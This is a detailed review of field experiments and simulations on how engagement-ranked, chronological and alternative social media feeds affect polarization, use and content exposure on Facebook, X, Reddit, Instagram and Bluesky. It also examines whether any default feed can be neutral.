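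One expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the study appeared to contradict the research that Meta had approved. Both results can be right, because the treatments were so different. Meta's like-minded experiment removed a little more than one uncivil post a day, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile ones from people who saw a lot of politics. A small sample doesn't explain the null result on Facebook either. A change of 2.11 degrees in the gap between the parties would be about 0.06 s.d. if the ratings varied as much as they did in the next experiment, which is three times the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could detect.

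### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit and compared several objectives at once. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their usual feeds or to one of five rankers, programs that reordered or replaced posts on all three platforms. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankers had won a competition for researchers. The team chose the other two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the work.

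- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic does the same but also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that go against political type, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
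- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two change only the order of posts, while the other three also change the candidate pool. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gives each post the score

S = B − ½P − ½T

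B is the average of six constructive qualities, P combines fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, and T combines toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose an argument about school funding that blames teachers has B = 0.50, P = 0.60 and T = 0.10, and a thank-you note to a neighbour has B = 0.40, P = 0.02 and T = 0.02. Uprank Bridging uses B alone, so it puts the argument first. With penalties of half of P and half of T subtracted from B, the note comes first, with a score of 0.38 against 0.15.

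Neither formula includes predicted engagement. But the platforms had already used their own ranking to pick the 45 to 50 posts that the extension reordered, so engagement still affected what people could see.

### A fall of 0.027 standard deviations

The table shows the average effect of each ranker compared with the usual feeds. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization (s.d.) | Reported experience (s.d.) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
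|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

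The polarization index combines thermometer ratings of both parties with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each. The pooled fall of 0.027 s.d. has a confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties started at about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.5. Stray and colleagues report the 1.5-degree drop in their abstract, but it is just short of statistical significance, with a confidence interval from about −3.0 to 0.1.

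They describe the 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 is the change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 is the change in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other. About half of the fall in that gap came from people cooling toward their own side, so on the earlier study's measure the new effect would be only about 0.7 degrees. It is also debatable whether cooling toward one's own party is an improvement, since someone could become disillusioned with both parties without being any fairer to either.

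The p-value for the pooled effect is about 0.02, which would not meet the threshold of 0.005 under a strict correction for the ten primary outcomes the team had registered. Most of the other outcomes showed no significant change: well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how far the other side supports it. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. A secondary measure of trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100.

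The positive result is still believable. All five estimates are in the same direction, and an earlier experiment, in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other political side, reduced polarization by a similar 0.03 s.d. But readers could reasonably want a replication before relying on it.

### What pooling hides

Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the five rankers, which protects against picking the best one afterwards. Pooling also makes a small effect easier to detect. It tests whether rankers designed by informed researchers tend to reduce polarization, but a platform choosing a default needs to know which ranker does, because it could not adopt the average of five.

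The experiment is too small to show which ranker reduces polarization most. The two rankers with statistically significant effects reduced it by about 0.04 s.d. and the weakest by 0.01, but the standard error of each estimate is nearly 0.02, so the difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.03 s.d. between two rankers would take several times as many people. The researchers say that the rankers in the first two rows of the table are not statistically distinguishable, though they raise the possibility that pushing toxic posts down matters more than pulling constructive ones up.

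The pooled figures for time seem to reflect mainly the two bridging rankers. They match the results for those two alone almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of all five rankers would be +0.13 minutes a day on X instead of +0.32, and −0.29 on Facebook instead of −0.37. The likely cause is how the model matches users. It compares people who joined at the same time and are equally far past their start date, but it gave the control group the bridging rankers' September start date. The other three rankers started in October, so most of their users had no match in the control group and dropped out of the comparison. The published increase on X therefore seems to leave out Diverse Approval, the one ranker that clearly reduced time there.

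### Time spent and a worse experience

The changes in time spent were small in absolute terms. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. The changes are more substantial as proportions, because people averaged only about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit through the extension. Time on X, for example, rose by about 11%. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not quite statistically significant.

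Stray and colleagues infer that a platform's existing ranking does not always make the best trade-off between business and society. If a different ranker can reduce polarization and increase use, X's engineers have missed a better option. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* states plainly that the team has no explanation for the pattern across platforms.

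A chance imbalance between the groups might explain part of this. Before the rankers started, people assigned to them averaged more time on Facebook than the control group (11.4 minutes against 10.4) and less on X (5.6 against 6.5). If everyone's recorded use later shrank by the same proportion, as people lost interest or removed the extension, the group that started higher would lose more minutes. The rankers would then appear to reduce use of Facebook and increase use of X even if they had no effect. The model subtracts each person's starting level, but this does not correct for a proportional decline. Reddit does not fit this explanation, since the control group started slightly higher there too. The safest reading is that the rankers caused no large loss of use, and the increase on X needs confirming.

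The evidence for a worse experience is stronger than the evidence for a fall in polarization. The survey asked whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.002). Most of that drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put unfamiliar sources into the feed.

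News in an election season may just be depressing, or the inserted posts may have been a poor match for the people who saw them. The team says it had little chance to test the rankers on users first. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by nearly as much as Add News, with no significant harm to people's experience, so it looks like the best candidate for another trial.

### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

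The experiment lost most of its participants. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week. About 53% of those completed at least one of the two later surveys. In all, the survey just before the election drew 5,700 responses and the last one, in January, drew 3,739. People left at almost the same rate in every group, so dropout probably did not cause the effects. But it does mean the effects apply to an unusual minority who were willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months for a small payment.

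The timing of the surveys weakens the claim that the experiment measured effects after people had fully adjusted to their new feeds. About 60% of the follow-up answers came from the pre-election survey. By then, three of the five rankers had run for about a month on X and Reddit and for only one or two weeks on Facebook. The final survey came about four months after the first rankers started, so even those rankers had less time to change people's minds than the six months given in the abstract, which is how long the extension ran.

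The treatment was also weak, because the extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. It recorded less than nine minutes of use a day on average, while half the participants said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media. For many of them, the rankers probably changed a tenth of their feed or less. Piccardi and colleagues had asked participants to use X only in the browser, and the participants averaged 44 minutes a day there. That alone could explain the larger effect in that study.

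Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform used such a ranker for everyone, including on phones, partly because people would adapt their posts to it. That is plausible, but people could also learn to make hostile points in the measured tone that the classifiers reward. Their posts would then score well without making the feed any friendlier.

The evidence that the rankers work on all three platforms is also weaker than the design suggests. Among people who had not used X before the rankers started, polarization fell by 0.015 s.d., with an interval for the change from about −0.05 to 0.02. That interval includes both zero and the overall effect, so the experiment does not show whether the rankers work on Facebook and Reddit. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, where people could use them on their phones.

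## What the experiments agree on and why they differ

The table compares the main experiments. In the second column, the feed before the arrow is the baseline and the feed after it is the one being tested.

| Platform and year | Feeds compared | Sample | Duration | Engagement | Content | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Ranked → unranked | 0.05% of users | Not published | Fewer interactions, more time | More from groups and unfollowed pages | Not measured |
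| Twitter, 2020 | Chronological → ranked | 9.3 million daily users | 4½ months of data | Not measured | Every party reached more people | Not measured |
| Facebook, 2020 | Ranked → chronological | 23,000 | 3 months | Time −21% | More political and untrustworthy posts, fewer uncivil ones | No detectable change |
| Instagram, 2020 | Ranked → chronological | 21,000 | 3 months | Time −11% | More political and untrustworthy posts | No detectable change |
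| Facebook, 2020 | Ranked → fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | Time about the same | Like-minded share down from 54% to 36% | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological → ranked | 1,206 | 7 weeks | +0.14 s.d. | More conservative posts, less news | Opinions 0.12 s.d. more conservative, polarization unchanged |
| X, 2023 | Ranked → chronological | 3,759 | 7 weeks | −0.06 s.d., not significant | More news | No detectable change |
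| TipTop (India), 2023 | Ranked → random | 231,814 | 1 month | Time −35% | Toxic posts seen −27% | No change on two policy questions |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Chronological → ranked | 1,475 in three groups | 8 weeks | No detectable change | More outrage and politics | Own party seen as more hostile, views no more extreme |
| X, 2024 | Ranked → hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | Slightly lower | Hostile posts −91% | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
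| X, 2024 | Ranked → hostile posts added | 529 | 1 week | No significant change | Hostile posts +23% | 2.5 degrees cooler toward the other party |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Ranked → five new rankings | 9,386 | Up to 4 months | Total time −2%, not significant | Depends on the ranking | Polarization −0.03 s.d. |

### Where the results agree

People generally use a platform less when it stops ranking their feed for engagement. Luo and colleagues put the losses from chronological feeds and from quitting Facebook at around 20% to 50%. The 11% drop in time spent on Instagram is well below that range, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the experiment had 21,000 volunteers (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Adam Mosseri's figure for Instagram, up to 50%, is more than four times as large, but he was referring to engagement rather than time, and to Instagram in 2026.

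Facebook's 2018 test is the main exception, since time spent went up. The Bluesky experiment provides little evidence about use because participants had to log in every day. Use fell little in experiments that kept most of the platform's own ranking, although The Decoder reports a slight drop in time and likes on X when hostile posts were ranked lower.

The effect on use also isn't always proportional to the share of the feed that changes. On the video platform Luo and colleagues studied, a campaign altered at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% that week, and use at night rose by nearly 15%.

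Hostile posts were more common in the ranked feed on Facebook, Twitter, X and Bluesky, and for the average user of TipTop. These studies used different definitions and ranking systems, so their agreement is fairly convincing. Results for other kinds of content varied. Ranked feeds had more politics than chronological ones on X and Bluesky, but less on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's ranked feed had less content from untrustworthy sources, which the company demoted, while X's had less than half as much news of any kind as its chronological feed. Hostility therefore looks like a common result of ranking for engagement, while the differences in other content seem to depend on the candidate pool and each company's additional rules.

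Switching between ranked and chronological feeds did not detectably change affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X, but it changed slightly when researchers chose posts for their hostile or constructive tone. Political opinions changed only in the X experiment, and only when people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one.

### Do the X and Meta results conflict?

Differences in the outcomes measured and the direction of the switch help reconcile the estimate from X with Meta's null results. The Facebook figures are Guess and colleagues' weighted estimates.

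| Switch | Outcome | Effect (s.d.) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, ranking on | Opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| X, ranking off | Opinions on policy and current events | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.06 |
| X, ranking on | Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Facebook, ranking off | Affective polarization | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
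| Facebook, ranking off | Issue polarization | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 |

The interval for opinions on X begins about where the Facebook intervals end. But the first row differs from the Facebook rows in both the direction of the switch and the outcome measured. When X users switched ranking off, as the Facebook volunteers did, their opinions did not detectably change either. Both studies also measured affective polarization and found almost no effect.

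So the results do not conflict. They would conflict only if an experiment had switched ranking on for Facebook users and ruled out a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in their opinions on current events, and nobody has published such an experiment.

Low statistical power cannot explain why Meta's experiments missed an effect of 0.12 s.d., which would have been about eight standard errors from zero in the Facebook experiment. Power is more of a problem for the X estimate, which may be too high. With a standard error of 0.043, only an estimate of at least 0.084 could reach significance. If the true effect were 0.06, a study of this size would detect it less than 30% of the time, and when it did, would overstate it by at least 40%.

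### Why only X found a shift in opinion

The direction of the switch is the best candidate for explaining the different results, because the X study compared both directions on the same platform, in the same weeks and with the same questions. The other difference is that its participants had chosen their starting feeds. Gauthier and colleagues think people keep following accounts they found through ranking, so switching to a chronological feed does not undo the ranking's influence.

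Even if so, taking posts away can still matter. In a 2024 experiment on X, people felt warmer toward the other party a week after hostile posts were moved down their feeds. But the experiment moved these posts down regardless of who wrote them, while a chronological feed keeps every post from the accounts a person follows. The two results are compatible if much of what affects people comes from the accounts they follow.

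Differences between platforms could explain why switching ranking on had an effect on X. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with around 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook in 2020. The classifiers and samples differed, but probably not enough to explain a gap that wide. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated seven ways of building a feed and found that the shape of the network changed the size of their effects on visibility but not the direction. We should therefore expect the same kind of ranking to have effects of different sizes on different platforms.

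The owner's politics cannot explain the difference between turning the algorithm on and off, since X had the same owner in both cases, but they might affect which way opinions move. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for a system that amplifies both sides. Such a system could move some people left and others right, leaving the average unchanged.

The choice of outcome matters for a similar reason. The University of St.Gallen suggests that party loyalties may shift more slowly than opinions. A measure of polarization can also miss a shift in opinion completely. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale where 100 is the most conservative. If both move 3 points to the right, the gap is still 40, whereas it grows to 43 if only Republicans move.

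In Meta's project, when people left Facebook in 2020, issue polarization rose among strong Democrats and fell, though not significantly, among strong Republicans. This could mean that both groups moved toward Democratic positions, and the two changes would largely cancel out in an average. This is only a subgroup result, but it shows how Meta's main measure could miss the kind of change that X's experiment found.

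The length of the experiments does not explain why the results differ. Meta's experiment lasted almost twice as long as the one on X but found less of an effect, while moving hostile posts within the feed changed people's feelings in a week.

### When people leave the platform altogether

An experiment in which people quit a platform gives a rough sense of how much changing its feed could do. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran one as part of Meta's project (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They paid 27% of 19,857 Facebook users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. A parallel experiment covered 15,585 Instagram users. Some people logged back in, so the researchers scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely.

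Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 standard deviations (s.d.), mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Their knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 s.d. They may also have become slightly better at recognising false stories (0.042 s.d.), but that result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Turnout changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

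Five weeks without Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 s.d., with an interval from −0.062 to just below zero, but this result was not statistically significant after the correction either. The effect on issue polarization was smaller than 0.04 s.d. in either direction. Given such small effects, it is not surprising that changing the order of posts had no detectable effect on polarization.

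But quitting does not set a strict upper limit. A feed can contain some posts that make people more hostile and others that make them less so, and quitting removes both, while a new ranking can remove the first kind and keep the second. People who quit one app can also still see feeds on others. Those who left Facebook spent about a quarter of the freed time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Those who left Instagram spent more than half of it on other apps, nearly all of that on social apps.

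The results on news knowledge help show how the two experiments fit together. If knowledge fell in proportion to time spent, the 21% drop in time under the chronological feed would reduce knowledge by 0.21 × 0.098, or about 0.02 s.d. Guess and colleagues' unweighted estimate of the loss was 0.035 s.d., with an interval that easily includes 0.02. So people may have known less news because they used Facebook less, not because of the order of the posts.

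The effect on voting is harder to interpret. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook reduced net votes for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but the estimate narrowly missed their threshold for significance. It is in the same direction as the X result. However, opinions of Trump barely changed, and a change that small would be expected to produce less than a third of the estimated shift in votes.

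Timing may matter too. In an earlier experiment, issue polarization fell by 0.10 s.d. when people left Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because people heard so much about politics elsewhere, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. The first explanation could also apply to feeds. Meta tested its chronological feed during a presidential campaign, while the X experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when there was less political news outside the feed.

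### Most people who post keep the old incentives

Every experiment in the table compared feeds for only some users, while most people who post were still writing for an audience with the platform's usual feed.

Suppose ranking gives an account's angry posts 50% more readers than its calm ones. If 1% of its audience switches to a chronological feed, where both kinds reach equally many people, the advantage falls to 49.5%, so the account has no reason to write differently. Meta's 23,000 Facebook volunteers were about one in 9,000 of the 208 million US adults in the project's data. If everyone switched, the advantage would disappear, and over time the account might write fewer angry posts.

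An experiment on a few readers cannot detect whether ranking has made writers angrier, because the chronological and algorithmic groups read posts from the same writers.

The central claim of *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) is that ranking gradually changes what is available for anyone to read, because it rewards some messages and teaches people which ones spread. Clementson argues that mixed results on short-term persuasion can therefore coexist with serious harm to the supply of information. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) had already warned against concluding from Meta's results that social media isn't responsible for encouraging divisive content.

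The null results do not settle whether ranking changes what people write. They would look the same if it had no effect, so they are not evidence of harm either. Clementson gives a reason to study writers but does not measure how much they change.

A larger rollout would not necessarily make the platform friendlier, since brands and campaigns might post more to fill chronological feeds. Some effects would spread beyond the platform. Allcott and colleagues note that removing Facebook for many people at once could change what news organizations cover.

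A direct test would switch the feeds of whole countries or language communities at randomly chosen dates and track both what people post and what they think. Only a platform could run a test that large. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can change feeds on open networks such as Bluesky without a company's permission. But if users join such an experiment one by one, most people who post will still have an audience that uses other feeds.

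### Simulating a chronological feed for everyone

Simulations can cover a whole network, though Condom-Tibau and colleagues caution that they depend on strong, often untestable assumptions. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 to simulate a chronological feed for 10% to 100% of users. Filtering for steady activity left each year's data with 75 to 90 politicians and news outlets ("leaders") and 7,393 to 9,432 users who retweeted them.

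For each user and leader, the model predicts the number of retweets in a month:

expected retweets = v × q × p

Here v is the number of leaders' posts the user sees, q is the fraction of those posts that come from this leader, and p is the chance that the user retweets a post from this leader after seeing it. In the ranked feed, q depends on how often the leader posts and how often similar users retweeted that leader the month before. In the chronological feed, users see only leaders they retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often each one posts. If someone retweeted only a newspaper that now posts 300 times a month and a politician who posts 100 times, three-quarters of their feed comes from the newspaper.

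With everyone on the chronological feed, users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts a month on average, although retweets rose in about a third of the months. The loss is fairly small, since users in the data averaged at least 11 retweets a month. Attention spread more evenly among leaders in every run. The average gain equaled about one more leader per user, and Pisani and colleagues think the model understates such gains by about half. The audiences of different groups of leaders also overlapped more in every run. Even with only 10% of users switched, overlap increased in 86% of runs.

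These changes could occur without a person's attitudes changing, so they are compatible with the null results on polarization. The researchers also tested a modified ranking that raised retweets by 3.8 per user, but its gains in diversity and overlap were about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed.

The model has some support, since it predicted retweets better than repeating the previous month's figures did in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy. But the model rests on several assumptions that favour the chronological feed or leave out likely drawbacks. It assumes that users see as many posts as before, although people on Facebook spent a fifth less time there. It also assumes that users never start retweeting a leader they did not retweet the month before, so it leaves out any benefit from the ranked feed introducing people to new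 sources. The data cover only the most consistently active users.

Most importantly, Pisani and colleagues' simulation switches every reader to a chronological feed but holds the number of leaders' posts fixed, so it solves only part of the problem with partial rollouts. Switching everyone would give leaders a stronger reason to post more. If a user's chronological feed contains two leaders who each post 100 times a month, and one of them doubles that to 200, that leader's share of the feed rises from half to two-thirds. In the fitted ranked feed, visibility grows more slowly than posting, so the same effort would gain less. The simulation cannot show how the feed would change if leaders did post more.

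## Is any default feed neutral?

A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post more often, so it is not neutral, even though it makes no predictions. This makes it harder to defend as the baseline that most of the experiments use and as the default that many critics of ranking want.

People mean at least four different things by that word. A feed might be neutral because its rule ignores predictions about the user, because it treats political sides alike, because it leaves users as they would have been without it, or because it shows them what they would choose on reflection. None of the usual feeds passes all four tests:

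| | Chronological feed | Random feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores predictions about the user | Yes | Yes, if the pool does too | No |
| Treats political sides alike | Same rule for all, but favours the side that posts more | Same rule for all, but repeats any imbalance in the pool | Same formula for all, but favours the side that draws more reactions |
| Leaves users as they would have been | No, it keeps the follows that ranking encouraged | No, users adapt to what is in the pool | No |
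| Shows what users would choose on reflection | Partly, through whom they follow | Only by luck | Partly, through what they react to |

A feed can also do well on one test and badly on another. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences came closest to what users said they wanted, but it showed them more content from their own political side than the ranked or chronological feed did.

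### Rules that ignore the user

Even a rule that makes no predictions requires decisions. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, point out that the designer of a chronological Facebook feed has to decide whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. In Facebook's 2018 test, including posts that friends had commented on helped fill the feed with content from pages that people did not follow. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be essentially useless.

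Even a designer who uses no predictions about the user has to decide whether to treat posts equally or accounts equally. Suppose a user follows two news outlets that each post 20 times a day and eight friends who each post once. The outlets supply 40 of the 48 posts, so news makes up 83% of a chronological feed. If the feed showed one post per account, news would make up two of the ten posts, or 20%.

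If the same user's engagement-ranked feed is 50% news, it has 0.6 times as much news as the chronological feed (50 / 83), so ranking appears to demote news. But it has 2.5 times as much as the feed that shows one post per account (50 / 20), so against that baseline ranking appears to amplify news.

The model of Italian Twitter by Pisani and colleagues puts both baselines on one scale. In this model, an account that posts A times gets visibility in proportion to A^γ, before any adjustment for the user's tastes. In the example, the share of news is therefore

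2 × 20^γ / (2 × 20^γ + 8)

When γ = 1, visibility is proportional to posting, which gives the chronological feed's 83%. When γ = 0, posting more doesn't affect visibility, and the result is 20%. A value of about 0.46 gives the ranked feed's 50%. When the researchers fitted the model to real retweets, γ was always below 1. Nothing in the formula makes any particular value from 0 to 1 neutral.

The chronological baseline also changes when people post more or less. If both outlets doubled their output to 40 posts a day, news would make up 91% of the chronological feed. If the ranked feed stayed at 50% news, its share would be 0.55 times the baseline's, and ranking would appear to demote news more heavily than before.

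Real feeds show a similar contrast. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed the Twitter feeds of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants, which Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds belonged to news organizations, and none of those six made the top ten in the ranked feeds. The Associated Press appeared in 52 participants' chronological feeds and 12 participants' ranked feeds, while the New York Times appeared in 56 chronological feeds and 23 ranked ones.

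Someone who thinks every post deserves an equal chance would say that Twitter was suppressing news, while someone who thinks every account deserves one might say that it was correcting for how often news outlets post. But posting frequency probably isn't the whole explanation, because accounts that linked to other websites more often also tended to lose reach, and news outlets link out frequently.

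A random feed has the same bias toward frequent posters if every post is equally likely to be drawn. In the example with two outlets and eight friends, each draw has an 83% chance of being news. Picking an account at random first, and then one of its posts, reduces that chance to 20%.

The result also depends on how the platform chose the pool. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Twitter, gives an example with ten readers and ten writers. The system picks four candidate posts for each reader, who looks only at the top one. Ranking puts a different writer first for each reader, so every writer gets one view.

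Writer J is in all ten pools but is the last choice for seven readers. If the system shuffles each pool, J has a one-in-four chance of coming first with each reader and can expect 2.5 views. Six other writers, each in only three pools, drop to 0.75 expected views. Shuffling has made the distribution of views less equal than it was under ranking.

The example is artificial, but Bower and colleagues say something similar can happen in practice. When a system finds too few candidates for a user, it may fill the gap with popular posts, which then appear in many candidate pools. The random feed on the Indian platform TipTop probably had this kind of bias, since its posts had far more views than a uniform draw would have produced.

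### Treating political sides alike

A feed can treat two political sides alike by applying the same rule to both or by giving both the same reach. The same rule can produce unequal reach, because the two sides post different things and have different followers.

In the balanced group, Efstratiou and colleagues classified accounts by whether left-leaning or right-leaning participants followed them. Left-leaning accounts generally reached more people in the chronological feeds, although Elon Musk's account, classified as right-leaning, reached the most. In the ranked feeds, right-leaning accounts reached more people. Ranking therefore favoured the right if the chronological feed counts as neutral, but if neutrality means equal reach, neither feed was neutral.

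To find out why right-leaning accounts gained, the researchers estimated how an account's change in reach related to its politics, its verification status, how often it posted provocative tweets, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. After they adjusted for the other factors, right-leaning accounts no longer gained more reach than politically neutral ones. The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from provocative posts and Musk's attention, and not necessarily from their politics.

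This only partly rules out political bias in the ranking system. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments, so the factors in the model did not explain the whole gap between left and right.

Whether the adjustments are appropriate also depends on what neutral means. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were provocative, compared with 22% of a left-leaning account's. Adjusting for this makes sense if neutrality means treating the same behaviour alike, but it hides a real difference in reach if neutrality means equal reach.

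Musk's attention is a harder case because he owned the company. He interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics made no difference, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. Adjusting for his attention excludes one way an owner could favour a side.

Engagement ranking is arguably even-handed too, since it applies one formula to everyone. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that Facebook's engineers wanted their system to be neutral toward all content, except posts that broke the rules or came close. They preferred to use data on user behaviour to decide what people should see. He argues that in practice this rewards people who know how to attract engagement or who benefit from other users' biases.

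Someone also has to choose the formula's weights. Facebook counted a reshare as worth 30 likes in 2018 and cut this to 1.5 in 2020. But different weights may not make the formula even-handed. Li and Gao report that, among X posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for sources with low credibility and 46% for sources with high credibility. Despite this difference, changing the weights in their simulation did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and could even widen it. Rules that amplified a post only if it was likely to draw replies or quotes did narrow the gap. Li and Gao attribute the problem to adding the terms together, which lets many expected likes make up for a lack of replies.

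### What people would choose on reflection

People follow accounts deliberately, so a chronological feed arguably shows them what they would choose on reflection. But a follow can be years old, and it applies to everything the account posts. Someone who wants to see only two of an outlet's 20 daily posts can't express that by following it.

Reactions are more recent and concern individual posts, but many involve little thought. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a female doctor's reminder about flu shots because she does not look like a stereotypical medical expert. The user then lingers on an angry video and later regrets watching it, but the system has recorded a preference for it.

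Surveys come closer to measuring what users would choose on reflection. In Milli and colleagues' survey, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but the chronological ones when the tweets were political. Their answers covered only tweets that one feed or the other had already selected. Considered choice is a useful goal for a default but hard to use as a baseline, because nobody can ask users about posts they have never seen.

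### Follow lists that ranking has already shaped

A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows, and earlier ranking may have influenced that. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, who had worked on recommender systems at Twitter, make this their main criticism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They add that search and follow suggestions can have the same effect. If either favours certain accounts, those accounts gain followers, and the chronological feed then shows them more often. When chronological and algorithmic feeds are compared, this advantage is counted as part of the neutral baseline.

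Lum and Lazovich demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts. In every round, each account posts a number drawn from the same bell curve, and a post is relevant to a user if its number is close to the user's own. The system shows each user the most relevant posts but gives a few favoured accounts a boost unrelated to relevance. Users have a 5% chance of following any account they see. After 50 rounds, they count how often the favoured accounts appear in the ranked and chronological feeds over the next five rounds.

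If the system has no bias during the first 50 rounds and then gives the favoured accounts a large boost, they appear about four times as often in the ranked feed as in the chronological one, so the measure works as intended. But if the boost was the same all along, the measured amplification is zero, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts are already as common in the follow lists as in the ranked feed and the two feeds show them equally often.

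The results can even show a bias in the wrong direction. When the simulated platform was once strongly biased and has since reduced that bias, the favoured accounts appear less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A researcher would conclude that the ranking system was suppressing those accounts, although it was still unfairly boosting them.

Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. Its users follow accounts at random from those they see, whereas real people's follow lists reflect their tastes as well as past ranking. The simulation shows that a measure of amplification can miss a large bias, but it doesn't estimate how much existing studies have missed. Gauthier and colleagues found evidence that X's ranked feed led people to follow more conservative accounts, which suggests that the problem is real on at least one platform.

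Some studies are less affected than others by ranking's influence on whom users follow. Lum and Lazovich call the work of Huszár and colleagues the best measurement so far of amplification on a real platform. Twitter had kept a random group of users on the chronological timeline since 2016, so ranking had influenced whom they followed less than it had for most other users. An audit that compares two feeds for someone who has used the ranked one for years does not reduce this influence.

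New users given a chronological default would build their follow lists without algorithmic ranking, so their feeds might look quite different from those of the existing users in these experiments, and they may respond differently to the default. None of the main experiments tracked such new users.

### Is a chronological feed still a fair reference point?

Defenders of simple rules usually value them for being predictable. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill that Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski introduced in the US Congress in 2021, reflects this view. It would have made platforms liable for some of the harm that their algorithms spread, but exempted any ordering that was "obvious, understandable, and transparent to a reasonable user". Its examples include chronological, alphabetical and random order.

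This argument has some merit. In a chronological feed, users can see why a post appears and can stop similar ones by unfollowing the account. Chronological feeds also benefit people who post. Narayanan, who does not want these feeds back, concedes that creators lose control over their reach as platforms rely less on follows, and that an algorithm change could wipe out a creator's audience at any time.

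Researchers also have a practical reason to prefer the chronological feed. Newest-first order stays much the same from year to year, whereas a company can change its ranked feed without telling anyone, as Meta did during the 2020 experiment. Audits such as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* still use the chronological feed.

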